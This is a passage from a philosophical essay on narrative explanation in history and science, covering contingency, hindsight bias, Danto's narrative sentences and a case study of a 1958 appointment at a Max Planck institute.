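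Most people would agree that this is a historical explanation, and it does not depend on anything that could easily have gone differently. But it also fits Hempel's account of explanation. If the plate moves about ten centimetres a year, an island five million years old should be about 500 kilometres from the hot spot, which is roughly where Kauai is. Someone who knew the plate's speed and the hot spot's position could work out the whole line of islands without being told about each one.

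The case also shows the difference between Gallie's two ways of strengthening a narrative, thickening and tightening. Adding the eruption that formed Oahu thickens the story by filling a gap between Kauai and Hawaii. It does little to tighten the story, because the hot spot would presumably still have produced Hawaii without Oahu. The islands belong together because they have the same cause, not because each led to the next. Álvarez Arias (2026), in *Non-causal Connections in Scientific Narratives*, argues that scientific narratives often rely on connections like this. He uses a case from the study of sediments to identify kinship relations, which give a changing thing continuity without explaining it causally. We see this kind of continuity when we recognise that scattered islands form a single chain, but it is the moving plate that explains the chain.

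Further north-west, the chain continues as atolls and underwater mountains, then bends sharply. The bend formed nearly fifty million years ago, and geologists have attributed it to a change in the movement of the plate, the hot spot or both. It can't be derived from the steady motion that accounts for the islands nearer Hawaii, so a geologist has to explain it by reporting that something changed at a particular time. The central subject is the same along the whole chain, but we need narrative most to explain the bend.

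The explanation of why insects have two pairs of wings is an example of thickening and tightening together. The weak version gives only the wings' origin in the many appendages of ancient crustaceans, whereas the ancestors of bats had a single pair of forelimbs that could become wings. Ereshefsky and Turner thicken this with Carroll's sequence of genetic changes and with changes in how the animals lived. The appendages were first gills on aquatic animals. Later insects had gills as larvae and wings as adults, and some of their descendants had wings and no aquatic stage. Biologists still debate where insect wings came from, so the details may change.

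Each of the genetic changes also tightens the explanation, because the number of wings depended on it. Without the last change, on Carroll's account, insects might have kept wings on segments that now have none. These steps are the kind of event Beatty looks for, because they made a difference and, as far as anyone knows, could not have been derived from the crustacean ancestor and the general principles of evolution. Tightening an explanation means showing what the outcome was contingent upon, so Ereshefsky and Turner's standard includes half of Beatty's account. Their standard leaves out his requirement that the steps might not have happened.

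### Where a story has most to add

They use that requirement again to explain why a thicker narrative is stronger. They draw a tree and ask how events got from A to an ending they call E4. Knowing only that the path began at A gives a weak explanation. Learning that it went through B1 and then C2 gives a stronger one, because we can see the path events took "through the thicket of branching possibilities". If such a tree forks in two at each of four steps, it has sixteen endings. A path through B1 can reach eight of them, and a path through B1 and C2 only four. The extra information strengthens the explanation by ruling out other endings. Adding another island on the straight part of the Hawaiian chain rules out almost nothing new.

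Ereshefsky and Turner could reply that ruling out endings is only one way to strengthen an explanation. They accept a referee's suggestion that a historical explanation may also be stronger because it applies to many situations, as Sterelny's robust process explanations do. But the more situations an explanation applies to, the easier it is to state as a general model, and the less it depends on the narrative of any one case. A historian might use Turchin's cycle to explain why an empire's crisis was likely, and still need a narrative to explain why it began with a particular governor's revolt.

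The weaker claim therefore withstands the objections that defeat the stronger one. Narratives can explain predictable outcomes, but a reader usually loses less when a model or a law replaces them. When an outcome depended on a series of junctures, removing the narrative removes information that the reader cannot recover from general principles. The copper and apples examples restrict the claim by showing that narrative suits contingent outcomes especially well when laws do not settle most of the path and what happened at the junctures made a substantial difference to the end. A central subject helps a writer decide which events belong in the story, though the proverb about the nail works without one.

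Historians disagree about whether the First World War was a robust outcome or a contingent one. In *Archduke Franz Ferdinand Lives!* (2014), the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow imagined a world in which the archduke survived and the war never came. If Sterelny is right that the war was robust, a historian can explain why a war broke out without describing most of what happened in Sarajevo on 28 June 1914. But on Lebow's view the explanation has to include the bomb that missed the archduke that morning and the wrong turning that later left his car stopped near Gavrilo Princip.

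## Whether stories mislead about the past

In a popular version of the assassination at Sarajevo, Princip was near the archduke's car only because he had gone to buy a sandwich. The historian Mike Dash looked into this in 2011 and found no sign of the sandwich in the early accounts. Princip had picked a spot on the route printed in the newspapers, hoping for another chance, and the driver turned there because nobody had told him that the plan had changed. The sandwich detail probably spread because it makes a better story, but it makes the assassination look more accidental than it was.

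Critics of narrative explanation think such errors are no coincidence. Some argue that stories satisfy us for reasons that have little to do with why things happened. Others object, more directly against Beatty, that a story told from its ending hides the alternatives he wants it to show.

### The feeling of having understood

Velleman (2003), in *Narrative Explanation*, asks what turns a list of events into a story. The usual answer is causation. In the novelist E. M. Forster's example, "the king died and then the queen died" only puts two deaths in order, but adding that she died of grief gives them a plot. The philosopher Noël Carroll similarly argued that Aristarchus proposing a sun-centred system and Copernicus proposing it again many centuries later do not form a narrative unless Aristarchus influenced Copernicus.

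Velleman's counterexample comes from Aristotle's *Poetics*. A man murdered Mitys of Argos, and later, while the murderer was watching a public spectacle, a statue of Mitys fell on him and killed him. This is a good story even for someone who thinks the statue fell by accident. Velleman thinks it holds together because the audience feels indignation at the murder and then satisfaction at the killer's death. He calls this sequence an emotional cadence, and he thinks a description of events qualifies as a story if it reliably starts a cadence and resolves it. Fear can start one because danger can arouse it without anything leading up to it, and frightened people act to escape. Grief can end one because mourners look back on something they already loved, and nothing they do will undo the loss.

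By the end, the audience has a settled attitude towards everything that happened. Velleman accepts this as a kind of understanding, but warns that people easily take it for knowledge of how the events came about, so that the audience "mistakes emotional closure for intellectual closure". He also thinks people believe such stories too readily, hearing about the statue and thinking "of course" when they should be asking what the chances were. He therefore advises philosophers of law to think twice before celebrating the use of stories in court.

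Velleman's evidence consists mostly of examples and the reader's own reactions to them, and he says that a careful audience can avoid the error. He doesn't measure how often people make it. The danger is still real for Beatty, because Velleman's examples of good material for stories include a lucky discovery and a narrowly averted tragedy. A narrator looking for junctures will often choose the same events as one looking for excitement.

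We can tell the two kinds of story apart by asking whether the ending depended on the earlier event. The statue would presumably have fallen on the man even if he had never harmed Mitys, but Darwin would probably have stayed at home if Wedgwood had not written his letter. Both stories have satisfying endings, and a satisfied reader has little reason to ask.

Prescott-Couch (2024), in *Narrative Understanding*, reports a related complaint that narratives rarely make their explanatory hypotheses explicit, seldom mention rival ones and almost never indicate which the evidence favours. Showing what else could have happened does not answer this complaint. A biographer could describe every course open to Darwin in August 1831 without considering whether his father was about to give way anyway. That possibility is a rival explanation of what did happen, and readers need to know why the biographer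 rejects it.

### Just-so stories

In Rudyard Kipling's *Just So Stories*, elephants have trunks because a crocodile seized a young elephant by the nose and pulled. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin accused evolutionary biologists of explaining traits in much the same way. A biologist would divide an organism into traits, think of a use for each, and conclude that natural selection had produced the trait for that use. If the explanation failed, the biologist would look for another use instead of questioning the method.

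Gould and Lewontin criticised, for example, an experiment on mountain bluebirds by the zoologist David Barash. He put a stuffed male near the nests while the resident males were away, first before there were any eggs and again at later stages of breeding. The males attacked the model most fiercely the first time, and Barash suggested that a male had most to lose at that stage from a rival mating with his partner. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the birds could have learned from the first encounter that the model was harmless. They added that other researchers had found no such guarding behaviour in a similar experiment on eastern bluebirds.

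Gould's objection to just-so stories is consistent with his later argument that historical explanations take the form of narrative, because the stories he attacked had very little history in them. They treated each animal like the marble in the bowl and left out the kind of step-by-step history that Beatty gave for the flatfish's eye. The objection therefore fits Beatty's view, although it also applies to any story that people accept only because it fits what they already believe.

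The palaeontologist Henry Gee went much further than Gould. He argued that fossils are so scattered in time that any story linking them as causes and effects is our own invention. Currie and Sterelny, who defend story-telling, agree that stories can be seductive, but they deny that the gaps in the evidence must remain. They distinguish idle speculation, which leads nowhere, from productive speculation, which gives researchers something to look for. In one of their examples, scientists used guesses about the muscles and anatomy of a sauropod, a giant long-necked dinosaur, to build a computer simulation. The simulation predicted how sauropods walked, and fossil trackways matched the prediction. Without the guesses, nobody would have known that the tracks were evidence about sauropod muscles and anatomy.

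Currie and Sterelny's main historical example is a set of chessmen, mostly carved from walrus ivory, found on the Scottish island of Lewis in the nineteenth century. Nancy Marie Brown argues in *Ivory Vikings* that an Icelandic woman called Margret the Adroit carved them early in the thirteenth century. No direct evidence connects Margret with the chessmen, but a saga mentions her as a carver in the time of Bishop Pall, a fine ivory crozier was found in the bishop's tomb, and Iceland was important in the trade in walrus ivory from Greenland. Currie and Sterelny do not claim that this proves Brown's theory. They suggest that chemical analysis of the ivory, or a comparison of carving styles, might link the chessmen to other work by Margret.

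Currie and Sterelny think coherence is a much stricter test than it sounds, because the more researchers know about a period, the fewer stories remain plausible. A story about Margret has to fit what historians know about medieval trade, craft skills and the politics of Icelandic bishops. Similarly, an account of how life returned to Krakatoa after the 1883 eruption cannot have plant-eating animals arriving before plants, or species arriving that did not live nearby.

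This seems to conflict with Farrell, who thinks consistency only makes a hypothesis worth considering. The disagreement is partly about words. Farrell means that the events in a story don't contradict one another, while Currie and Sterelny mean that the story agrees with a large body of independent knowledge. That kind of agreement is evidence, but it may still leave several plausible hypotheses. Many scholars think the chessmen came from Trondheim in Norway, where craftsmen also worked walrus ivory. Adding more plausible details about Margret would not help decide between the two places, and it would make the story as a whole less likely to be true. People often judge the opposite, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction effect.

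Currie argued in *Narratives, mechanisms and progress in historical science* (2014) that scientists' explanations of the past sometimes become messier over time. He calls a narrative simple if it contains few details and treats its subject as an instance of a regularity. For example, the "snowball earth" hypothesis explains ancient glaciers near the equator by a general process, in which ice reflects sunlight and so cools the planet further. A complex narrative is one that no single regularity covers, and his example is the explanation of sauropods' enormous size. Palaeontologists have tried to explain it by one general factor, such as the amount of oxygen in the air, but a more recent account combines egg-laying, fast growth, lungs like those of birds, and small heads that did not chew and could therefore sit at the end of a long neck. Currie thinks that scientists are sometimes right to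 replace a unified explanation with an untidy one. A love of good stories does not easily explain this change, since the oxygen version is much easier to tell.

Formal models can mislead about the past as well. Currie and Sterelny discuss *A Cooperative Species* by the economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis, who model the parts of human cooperation one at a time. In their model of punishment, people punish freeloaders only when enough others nearby are willing to join in, so punishing does each of them little harm and the practice can spread. The people in the model must already be able to signal their willingness, understand one another's signals and act together. Currie and Sterelny object that these abilities probably evolved late, in societies that were already very cooperative, whereas punishment would have to come early if it made cooperation possible. Modelling the parts separately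 hid this problem, which appears only when someone tells the story in order and asks what human ancestors were like at each stage.

### Explaining people by what they wanted

Unlike the history of Krakatoa's plants, most histories are about people with plans. The philosopher Alexander Rosenberg thinks these histories go wrong when they explain what people did by what they believed and wanted. Prescott-Couch quotes his 2012 remark that "we are suckers for a good story", which Rosenberg developed into an argument against narrative history in *How History Gets Things Wrong* (2018). The argument runs roughly as follows. The habit of attributing beliefs and desires to people, which psychologists call theory of mind, evolved because it helped our ancestors deal with one another at close quarters. Neuroscientists have since studied how brains store information, for example in sea slugs that learn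 to withdraw their gills and in rats that find their way around a box. They have found changes in the connections and firing of cells, but nothing that could be *about* the world as a belief is supposed to be. Rosenberg concludes that such beliefs and desires don't exist, so histories that rely on them are false however good their documents are.

The weakest step in Rosenberg's argument is the move from cells to persons. Finding no belief in a single cell does not show that a whole person has none, just as finding no traffic jam inside any one car does not show that the road is clear. Rosenberg can reply that neuroscience should at least hint at how beliefs arise from cells, and that so far it has not. Philosophers of mind have not resolved this dispute, and it would be rash to give up narrative history because of it.

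Even if Rosenberg were right about the brain, narrative history might keep much of its value. Astronomers can use Newton's theory of gravity to predict where the moon's shadow will fall, although Einstein showed that the theory is not exactly true. Similarly, whatever was going on in Darwin's father's brain, his consent depended on Wedgwood's advice. Rosenberg's argument also doesn't apply to narratives that don't involve minds, such as the account of the flatfish.

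Rosenberg's stronger point is that historians cannot check motives well. Eddington left photographs, calculations and letters, but historians still disagree about his motives. More documents often add statements of motive without settling which ones people acted on. A narrator can respond by relying less on private reasons and more on what people publicly said or did, such as the condition Darwin's father set.

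Another complaint is that stories focus on individuals and miss the larger arrangements that limit what they can do. Prescott-Couch takes this seriously. One of his examples is Matthew Desmond's *Evicted* (2016), which follows landlords and tenants in Milwaukee. The book's causal claims are quite general. Fear of eviction stops tenants from demanding repairs, and eviction makes families lose their possessions, disrupts their children's schooling and pushes them into expensive housing in dangerous areas. Desmond could have stated these claims in a page, and he has also estimated the effects of eviction statistically.

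Prescott-Couch rejects the common defence that stories convey something else, such as the meaning of events or what an experience is like. In his view, if an event has a meaning, a writer can state it and argue for it, and a skilfully constructed story is a poor guide to experience because it gives readers information the characters lack. His own defence starts from the idea that someone can know an explanation without understanding it well. For example, you might read in an encyclopedia that the French Revolution arose from the failures of the old regime but be unable to say what those failures were. Understanding also takes skill, including working out what would have happened if the causes had been different.

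He compares a story to a reverse phone book, which lists the same names and numbers as an ordinary one but lets you look up a name by its number. A reader who has followed Desmond's tenants from one home to the next may be quicker to imagine what a change in the law would do to their children than someone who has only a diagram. He adds that narratives can attune readers to a situation, giving them feelings and motives that fit it. This is nearly the opposite of Velleman's warning, since here emotion helps people understand the social world. But it depends on the feelings fitting the situation, and a misleading story can arouse strong feelings too.

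The skill is more useful than the feeling for the claim that narrative suits contingent outcomes. At a juncture, a reader has to work out what would have happened if something had been different. An experiment could test whether readers of *Evicted* do this better than readers of Desmond's statistics.

### Whose ending is it?

Besides truth and feelings, values affect how people tell stories. Turner and AboHamad argue that values contribute to a narrative's power to explain, both on Beatty's account and on the one Turner developed with Ereshefsky. Most surprisingly, they argue that this happens even in natural history, where nobody is to blame for what happened.

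One of their cases is trichromatic vision, colour vision with three kinds of receptor in the eye. Early vertebrates had four kinds. Mammals lost two of them, probably while they were mainly nocturnal, and most mammals still have only two. In an ancestor of the monkeys and apes of Africa and Asia, a gene for one of the remaining kinds was duplicated, and the copies came to respond to different wavelengths. Howler monkeys in the Americas gained a third kind separately. Biologists have suggested that trichromatic vision helped these animals find ripe fruit or young leaves.

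Told this way, the story ends with a gain, and the obvious alternative is that primates never evolved the ability to tell red from green. That alternative may seem worth mentioning because we are among those primates. Somebody who studies birds, many of which have kept all four kinds of cone pigment, might tell the same events as a loss that a few mammals have partly reversed. A doctor might end with colour blindness, which affects about one in twelve men of northern European descent. The two copies of the gene lie side by side on the X chromosome and are so alike that they sometimes misalign when eggs form, which can leave a son without a working copy of one of them.

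These narrators could agree about every mutation. Their interests determine which outcome they explain and what they contrast it with, but not whether the gene was duplicated or what would have happened without the duplication. So values need not make a narrative false, though readers may go wrong if they assume that the turning point one narrator chose is the only important one. Values cause more trouble when they affect a narrator's judgement of which alternatives were open. For example, someone eager to blame an official may be too quick to believe that the official could have acted differently.

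### Reading back from the end

Beatty sees a story as a path through a maze, with other paths leading off it. Mink thought that a reader who has finished the story no longer sees it that way. Gallie had compared following a story to watching a cricket match, where spectators know the possible results but not which one will happen. Mink was more interested in how we understand a story once we know the ending, since readers of history often know it before they start. In a 1970 essay, he argued that the reader then grasps all the events together, each in its relation to the outcome. Time becomes "the river in aerial view, upstream and downstream seen in a single survey". An early event might have led to various things, but in retrospect it had to be there for the story to reach its end, and Mink thought that this backward necessity cancels the forward contingency.

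If so, narrative is a poor form for contingent outcomes, because the better a reader understands the story, the less it will seem that events could have gone differently. One reply is that the necessity comes from how we describe the events. Danto called sentences "narrative" when they describe an event by referring to a later one, such as "the Thirty Years War began in 1618". Nobody could have known this in 1618. An event that began the Thirty Years War must have led to thirty years of war, but only because we have described it that way. We can also describe it as some Protestant nobles throwing two imperial governors out of a window in Prague, and that description doesn't imply how long any war would last.

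Mink's backward necessity comes from describing events in light of how the story ended, and it does not show that they had to lead there. A careful narrator can describe an event both by what it led to and by what it was at the time, calling Wedgwood's drive to Shrewsbury the event that made Darwin's career and then reminding readers that on 1 September 1831 it was only an uncle giving his nephew a lift. But Mink may still be right about what happens in readers' minds, and the distinction will not help readers who fail to notice it.

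The narrative theorist Richard Walsh raises a different worry in *Eventuality in Fiction* (2022). He treats narrative as a quick and useful way of making sense of change as one thing leading to another, although in the world countless things affect one another at once. For Walsh, contingency is what remains when narrative fails to make sense of this complexity. He illustrates the idea with "One of the Missing", Ambrose Bierce's story of the American Civil War. Jerome Searing, a scout, finds the enemy in retreat and, instead of reporting it, stops to take a shot at them from a farm building. A bored enemy artillery captain fires at what he takes for some officers on a hill, misses, and brings the building down. Searing wakes up trapped in the wreckage with his own rifle pointing at his forehead. He pushes a piece of wood against the trigger to kill himself and dies of terror, although the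 rifle had already gone off when the building fell.

Bierce explains the shell by going back to the captain's birth near the Carpathian Mountains and following him through disgrace and exile to New Orleans. He remarks that if any detail had been different, Searing might have fired that morning. Bierce cannot list everything that had to go right, so he attributes the whole arrangement to a Power that has been working towards this result since the beginning of time. Walsh reads this as irony. A writer can tell a story about all those conditions at once only by pretending that somebody planned them, and then the event no longer happens by chance.

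Walsh makes the same point about the butterfly whose wings supposedly cause a distant hurricane. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz meant that two weather systems differing by one butterfly could end up very different. People retell this as a story in which the butterfly sets off a series of events, but Walsh says nobody could trace such a series even in principle.

This limits Beatty's account. On his account, a juncture belongs in a narrative because a different turn there would have led elsewhere. The butterfly meets that condition as well as Wedgwood's letter does, and so do an enormous number of other butterflies. The letter is worth a paragraph because we can follow its effects one step at a time. Narrative works best when an outcome depends on a few events whose consequences someone can trace. If the outcome depends a little on almost everything, a narrator can say that it was contingent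 but can't show how.

Walsh uses Bierce's story to work out his ideas, not to prove them. He also thinks that literary fiction can draw attention to the limits of narrative, as Bierce does by dwelling on how improbable Searing's situation is. A historian can do something similar, more plainly, by admitting that an event was an accident and leaving it unexplained.

### Knowing how it turned out

Psychologists have studied how knowing an ending affects people's sense of the alternatives. Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975) reports experiments in which people read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as the fighting between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. Some participants estimated the probability of four possible endings from the account alone. Others read the same account with one of the four endings added as what had really happened, which was false for most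 of them. They also estimated how likely each ending had been, based on the events before it. The table gives the average estimates for each ending, rounded to whole percentages.

| Ending | Estimate by people who did not know the ending | Estimate by people who read that this ending had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34 | 57 |
| Gurkha victory | 21 | 38 |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32 | 48 |
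| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12 | 27 |

People thought each ending was more likely if they believed it had happened. They also changed their minds about which facts in the account were relevant, which looks very much like backshadowing in a laboratory.

Some increase is reasonable, because an outcome is evidence about how likely it was. Suppose someone has no idea how the chances were divided among four endings, so she gives each a probability of 25%. On a standard calculation, learning that one of them happened should raise her estimate for that ending to 40%, an increase of 15 percentage points. The average rise in the table is about 18 points. Fischhoff's participants had read an account of the situation, so a single outcome should have raised their estimates by less than hers, but the figures alone do not show how much of the rise was an error.

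Fischhoff's second experiment is more telling because learning from the outcome could not justify a higher probability. He told people the ending and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it, and they still gave it too high a probability. In a third experiment, people overestimated the probability that others who didn't know the ending would have given it. They seemed largely unaware that knowing the ending had affected their judgement.

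The result has held up well. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), Chen, Kwan and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 890 participants and found that the groups differed by an average of 0.60 standard deviations, usually regarded as a medium-sized difference. In 2004, Guilbault and colleagues combined 95 studies of the bias and found a smaller average difference of 0.39.

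These experiments support Mink's description of readers more than the charge against narrative. Everyone in Fischhoff's study of the Gurkhas read the same account, and knowing the ending changed their judgments. A covering-law explanation of the same war would also have to state the outcome, and would then argue that it was to be expected. Hindsight bias therefore affects anyone who explains the past, and it makes a historian's reminders of other possibilities more useful.

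It is less certain whether such reminders work. Paul Slovic and Fischhoff reported in 1977 that people showed less hindsight bias after considering how they would have explained the opposite result. In 1988 the psychologist Hal Arkes and colleagues gave 194 neuropsychologists a case history with three possible diagnoses, and told some of them which one was correct. Fewer neuropsychologists showed the bias if they first had to write down one reason why each diagnosis might be right.

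Asking people for many alternative outcomes can increase hindsight bias. In *When debiasing backfires* (2002), Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker returned to the war between the British and the Gurkhas and asked people to list either two or ten ways it could have ended differently. Those asked for ten showed more hindsight bias than those asked for two. The researchers' explanation was that people found it hard to think of ten and took the difficulty as a sign that there had not been many alternatives.

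In 1996, Neal Roese and James Olson found in experiments that thinking about how a different earlier event would have changed an outcome could make that outcome seem *more* predictable, because it gave people a cause that explained it. So a historian who shows that Darwin's voyage depended on Wedgwood should also remind readers that Wedgwood might have agreed with Darwin's father.

In sideshadowing, unlike in these exercises, the narrator supplies the alternatives, so readers do not have to struggle to think of them. This should avoid the trouble with the list of ten. But nobody can tell from a few paragraphs about the Gurkhas how well it works over a whole book like Radick's, whose readers have known since school that Mendel's ideas won.

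## Whether a narrative can run forward in time

The hindsight bias that Fischhoff measured can't distort a story about the next ten years, because its writer doesn't know how those years will turn out. But historians also rely on knowing the outcome to choose which events to include. A biographer of Darwin knows that he sailed, and can therefore tell that Wedgwood's letter belongs in the story and that the weather in Shrewsbury on the day it arrived probably doesn't. A story about the future has no outcome to explain, so its writer has to choose events without knowing what they will lead to.

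### What nobody could have written in 1618

Arthur Danto illustrated the difficulty in the 1960s with an imaginary Ideal Chronicler, who knows everything as it happens, including what people are thinking, and records it immediately and without mistakes. In May 1618 he can record that nobles threw two governors out of a window in Prague, but not that the Thirty Years War has begun. He can record Isaac Newton's birth in Lincolnshire on Christmas Day 1642, but not that a great physicist has been born.

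So his chronicle can contain no narrative sentences, which describe an event by referring to a later one. People use such sentences in ordinary talk. Roth (2017), in *Essentially narrative explanations*, gives the example that the 40th President of the United States starred in *Bedtime for Bonzo*. The film dates from 1951, and Ronald Reagan became president in 1981. So an event in 1981 added to the truths about 1951, and later events may add more.

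The Chronicler would have known what disease the plague's victims had in the fourteenth century, though they did not. He still could not have written, when the first people fell ill, that the Black Death had begun, because he did not know what would follow. If the world were deterministic, someone who knew all its laws as well as everything the Chronicler knew could have worked out in 1618 that the fighting would last thirty years. Danto gave his Chronicler no such power, and real people don't have it either.

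Biologists face the same problem. *What did Danto show?*, a recent paper on his legacy, takes an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Suppose a storm carries a few lizards to an island that had none. If their descendants stay apart from the main population long enough to become a separate species, the storm was the start of a new species. If they die out, or a second storm returns them to the main population, it was not. Nothing about the lizards on the day they land settles which of these is true, so a biologist can identify the start of the species only much later.

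Roth draws the stronger conclusion that some events exist as things to be explained only within a narrative. His main example is Raul Hilberg's history *The Destruction of the European Jews* (1961), which showed how officials carried out the murder through file notes, memoranda and telegrams, most of them ordinary when read alone. Hilberg wrote that the fate of European Jewry was sealed when a civil servant first defined "non-Aryan" in an ordinance early in 1933. Roth rewords this as a narrative sentence, "The Holocaust began in 1933". No single place or day contains the whole event. On Roth's account, it became something for historians to explain only when Hilberg arranged the documents as one process, so the narrative supplied both the event and its explanation.

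Roth does not mean that the killings depended on anybody's later description of them. But his example may not fully support his view, because historians were not the first to describe the separate killings as one event. The officials who coordinated the murders in 1942 already thought of them as one undertaking and had their own name for it. Still, if Roth is right about even some events, a person writing about the future may fail to guess which outcome will occur, and may also have no way of identifying the outcome that later historians will most want to explain.

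Roth finds the same pattern in an experiment that Beatty and Carrera discussed. Researchers started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from one strain and kept them in identical conditions. After about 31,500 generations, one population evolved the ability to feed on citrate, which had been in their surroundings all along. The researchers had frozen samples every 500 generations, so they could thaw some from before the change and let them evolve again. The ability arose repeatedly in these replays, which suggests that this line had already acquired changes that made it possible. Beatty and Carrera stressed that nobody could have predicted those changes. Roth replies that hindsight is what matters, since nobody could have known the changes were important until a population began eating citrate. Both seem right. The frozen samples let the biologists return to an earlier point, which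 no historian can do, but they had to know the outcome before they could tell which point to return to.

### Two reasons for not knowing

*What did Danto show?* accepts the examples and disputes their importance. It distinguishes two reasons why someone with full information about the present may still miss what an event will explain: the matter is not yet settled, as with the war in 1618, or nobody has the necessary concept. For example, on a tour of Wales in 1831, Darwin and Sedgwick spent hours looking for fossils in a valley called Cwm Idwal and overlooked the scored rocks and heaps of debris that a glacier had left all round them. Darwin recognised this evidence only years later, when he had learned to think of such valleys as the work of ice.

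These limits affect other sciences too, so they don't make history special. They don't require a special theory of explanation either. On Woodward's account of causes, for example, once the war has taken place we can say that the events in Prague caused it. *What did Danto show?* concludes that the practical consequences are small, because everyone already knows that we can't explain something until it has happened.

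That is a reasonable answer for historians, who can wait, but a prince deciding in 1618 whether to send troops had to choose at the time, and both limits applied to him.

Louis Mink observed that we may be able to predict that a famine will make people migrate, but not how many will go, when, or where. Every event may be predictable under some descriptions and unpredictable under others. In the summer of 1618, a war of some kind in Bohemia was a fair guess, but a thirty-year war that drew in Sweden and France was not. So a story about the future is more likely to be wrong the more exactly it describes the outcome. Similarly, the evolution of some twig lizard on Jamaica was closer to inevitable than the evolution of a particular species of twig lizard.

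The philosopher Maurice Mandelbaum had made a related point against Danto and Gallie in *A Note On History As Narrative* (1967). He argued that a known outcome guides the selection of facts in any explanation, whether or not it is a story. Hempel's radiator example supports this. We mention the screwed-on lid and the freezing night because the radiator cracked. A mechanic who looked at the car the evening before, without knowing what would go wrong, would have had just as much reason to mention the tyres. If Mandelbaum is right, covering-law explanations, like narratives, lose this guide when applied to the future, and someone has to decide what to predict before they can serve as predictions.

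### Whether people live their stories

Some philosophers think people routinely use stories to face the future. Alasdair MacIntyre wrote that "stories are lived before they are told". He thought a person sees herself in the middle of a narrative as she acts, and considers how it will look when it is over. David Carr similarly argued that we constantly try to see our own actions as a storyteller would. Mink had held the opposite, that stories are told and not lived, because plans are miscarried and battles decisive only in retrospect.

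Van den Akker, in *Knowledge and Narrative* (2025), sides with Mink. In the *Odyssey*, Telemachus fetches weapons from the armoury for himself and his father but leaves the door open, and the suitors they are fighting get in and arm themselves. Telemachus later accepts that this was his doing. He could not have understood his action as arming the suitors at the time, but a narrator can describe it that way from the start. For van den Akker, this difference between what the actor and the narrator can know is essential to storytelling, and anticipation cannot remove it.

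He is right that Telemachus could not occupy the narrator's position. But Carr's argument only requires that people try to occupy it, and they often come close enough to act on the result. When Darwin wrote to accept the place on the *Beagle*, he could describe his letter as the beginning of a voyage round the world, although the ship might have sunk in the Channel. Like a narrative sentence, that description refers to a later event, but it is based on what Darwin intended, whereas a historian's would be based on knowing what happened.

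### Choosing a director in Berlin

People on committees write down intentions of this kind, and historians can later compare the papers with what happened. In *Narratives of contingency as historical evidence for philosophical arguments of contingency* (2026), Wessel de Cock does so for a decision about genetics in West Germany. The stories that people tell when they believe they face a juncture are his "narratives of contingency". He sets three constraints for any case study meant as evidence that science could have developed differently:

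1. It should identify a juncture in a particular course of development and explain why several paths were plausible there.
2. It should name a factor that connects people's decisions with the start of a path, and explain why the path became hard to leave.
3. It should say at what level it makes the claim, such as one laboratory, an institution or a whole discipline.

In 1958 the Max Planck Society, West Germany's leading organisation for basic research, needed a new director for its institute of heredity in Berlin. Directors held their posts for life and had almost unlimited control over what their institutes studied, so the appointing commission knew it was setting the institute's research for decades. Biologists had begun to study genes at the level of molecules, mostly in bacteria and viruses, and nobody was sure how far these methods would reach.

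The biochemists Otto Warburg and Feodor Lynen wanted Fritz Kaudewitz, a young bacterial geneticist, as sole director. Warburg said mammalian genetics had produced nothing fundamentally new in thirty years and belonged in the health offices. They cited the society's predecessor, whose great prewar discoveries they credited to small institutes under young men who spent all their time on experiments. Lynen also recalled that chemists, physicists and physiologists had never worked together as hoped at an institute founded for that purpose in Heidelberg in 1927.

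Most of the commission predicted a different future. Gunther Lehmann, who chaired it, and the society's successive presidents Otto Hahn and Adolf Butenandt wanted to house bacterial and mammalian genetics together. They expected the new methods to revive the older field and politicians to keep paying for research on human heredity. Karl Thomas, the society's director of medical research, predicted that the state would stay interested because a growing welfare state would allow more of what he called genetically undesirable offspring to survive. Others cited nuclear energy, or even a nuclear war, as reasons the interest would last.

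The commission proposed appointing Kaudewitz with Hans Grüneberg, a mouse geneticist who had fled to Britain when the Nazis came to power. By mid-1960 Grüneberg had withdrawn, possibly after an apparent incident of antisemitism when he presented his plans in Berlin. Commission members had repeatedly described him as the only first-class researcher in his field who spoke German, and they now treated the joint plan as impossible. Kaudewitz became sole director and quickly began to dismantle the work on mammals and humans. He left for Munich in 1962, but the institute kept its new direction, became an institute of molecular genetics in 1964, and did little work on mammals until 1994.

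The commission's stories were good in some respects. Its members recognized the juncture at the time and named two paths that both seem to have been open. Grüneberg had a strong record and funding from British and American bodies, and de Cock suggests that the joint institute might have brought molecular methods to mammalian genetics about ten years earlier. The members were also right that their choice would last. But an event that appeared in neither story, as de Cock reports them, settled the matter. Early in 1960 a member of the commission could have described Kaudewitz's appointment as one half of a partnership. By the end of the year it was the start of an institute without mammalian genetics. Only the second description is a true narrative sentence, and nobody could have written it when the commission made its choice.

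The study is limited as evidence about foresight because De Cock defines contingency from the decision-makers' point of view and explicitly excludes unforeseen discoveries that redirect a field. His method therefore finds only the junctures that people noticed. He also asks whether the techniques of the early 1960s were good enough for work on mammals. Still, the study gives historians much better evidence about whether the joint institute was a real alternative than they have for most options that were never pursued.

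Stories told in advance, unlike stories about the past, can also help to bring about what they describe, because people who believe them may choose differently. In the early 1960s, according to de Cock, advocates of molecular biology in several countries pointed to new institutes and government programmes elsewhere and told their own governments to catch up. People who had recently favoured combining the old and new genetics came to think that a separate discipline was inevitable, and funded it.

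### What a fairy tale can teach a graduate student

De Cock's evidence concerns how people reasoned, not whether they reasoned well. Flowerree (2024), in *Reasoning Through Narrative*, offers a test for that. She starts with a discouraged graduate student whose supervisor tells him the story of St George and the dragon, and adds that the student is George and the dissertation is the dragon. The student concludes that he must not give up and that he will have his life back when he finishes, but not that he needs armour. He has drawn conclusions about his own future from a story in which nothing is true.

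In what Flowerree calls the modal model, a story shapes our sense of what is possible, probable, required or forbidden, but is neither true nor false by itself. A reader first takes up the story in a particular version, or frame, which makes some features stand out. The story yields claims that can be true or false only once the reader puts real people and things in the places of the characters. Flowerree says that a frame is reliable if someone who uses it draws mostly accurate conclusions in the situations where she tends to use it. That person is then justified in relying on the frame unless she learns something that undermines it. She doesn't need to know how reliable it is, just as a sailor doesn't need to know exactly how accurate his instruments are.

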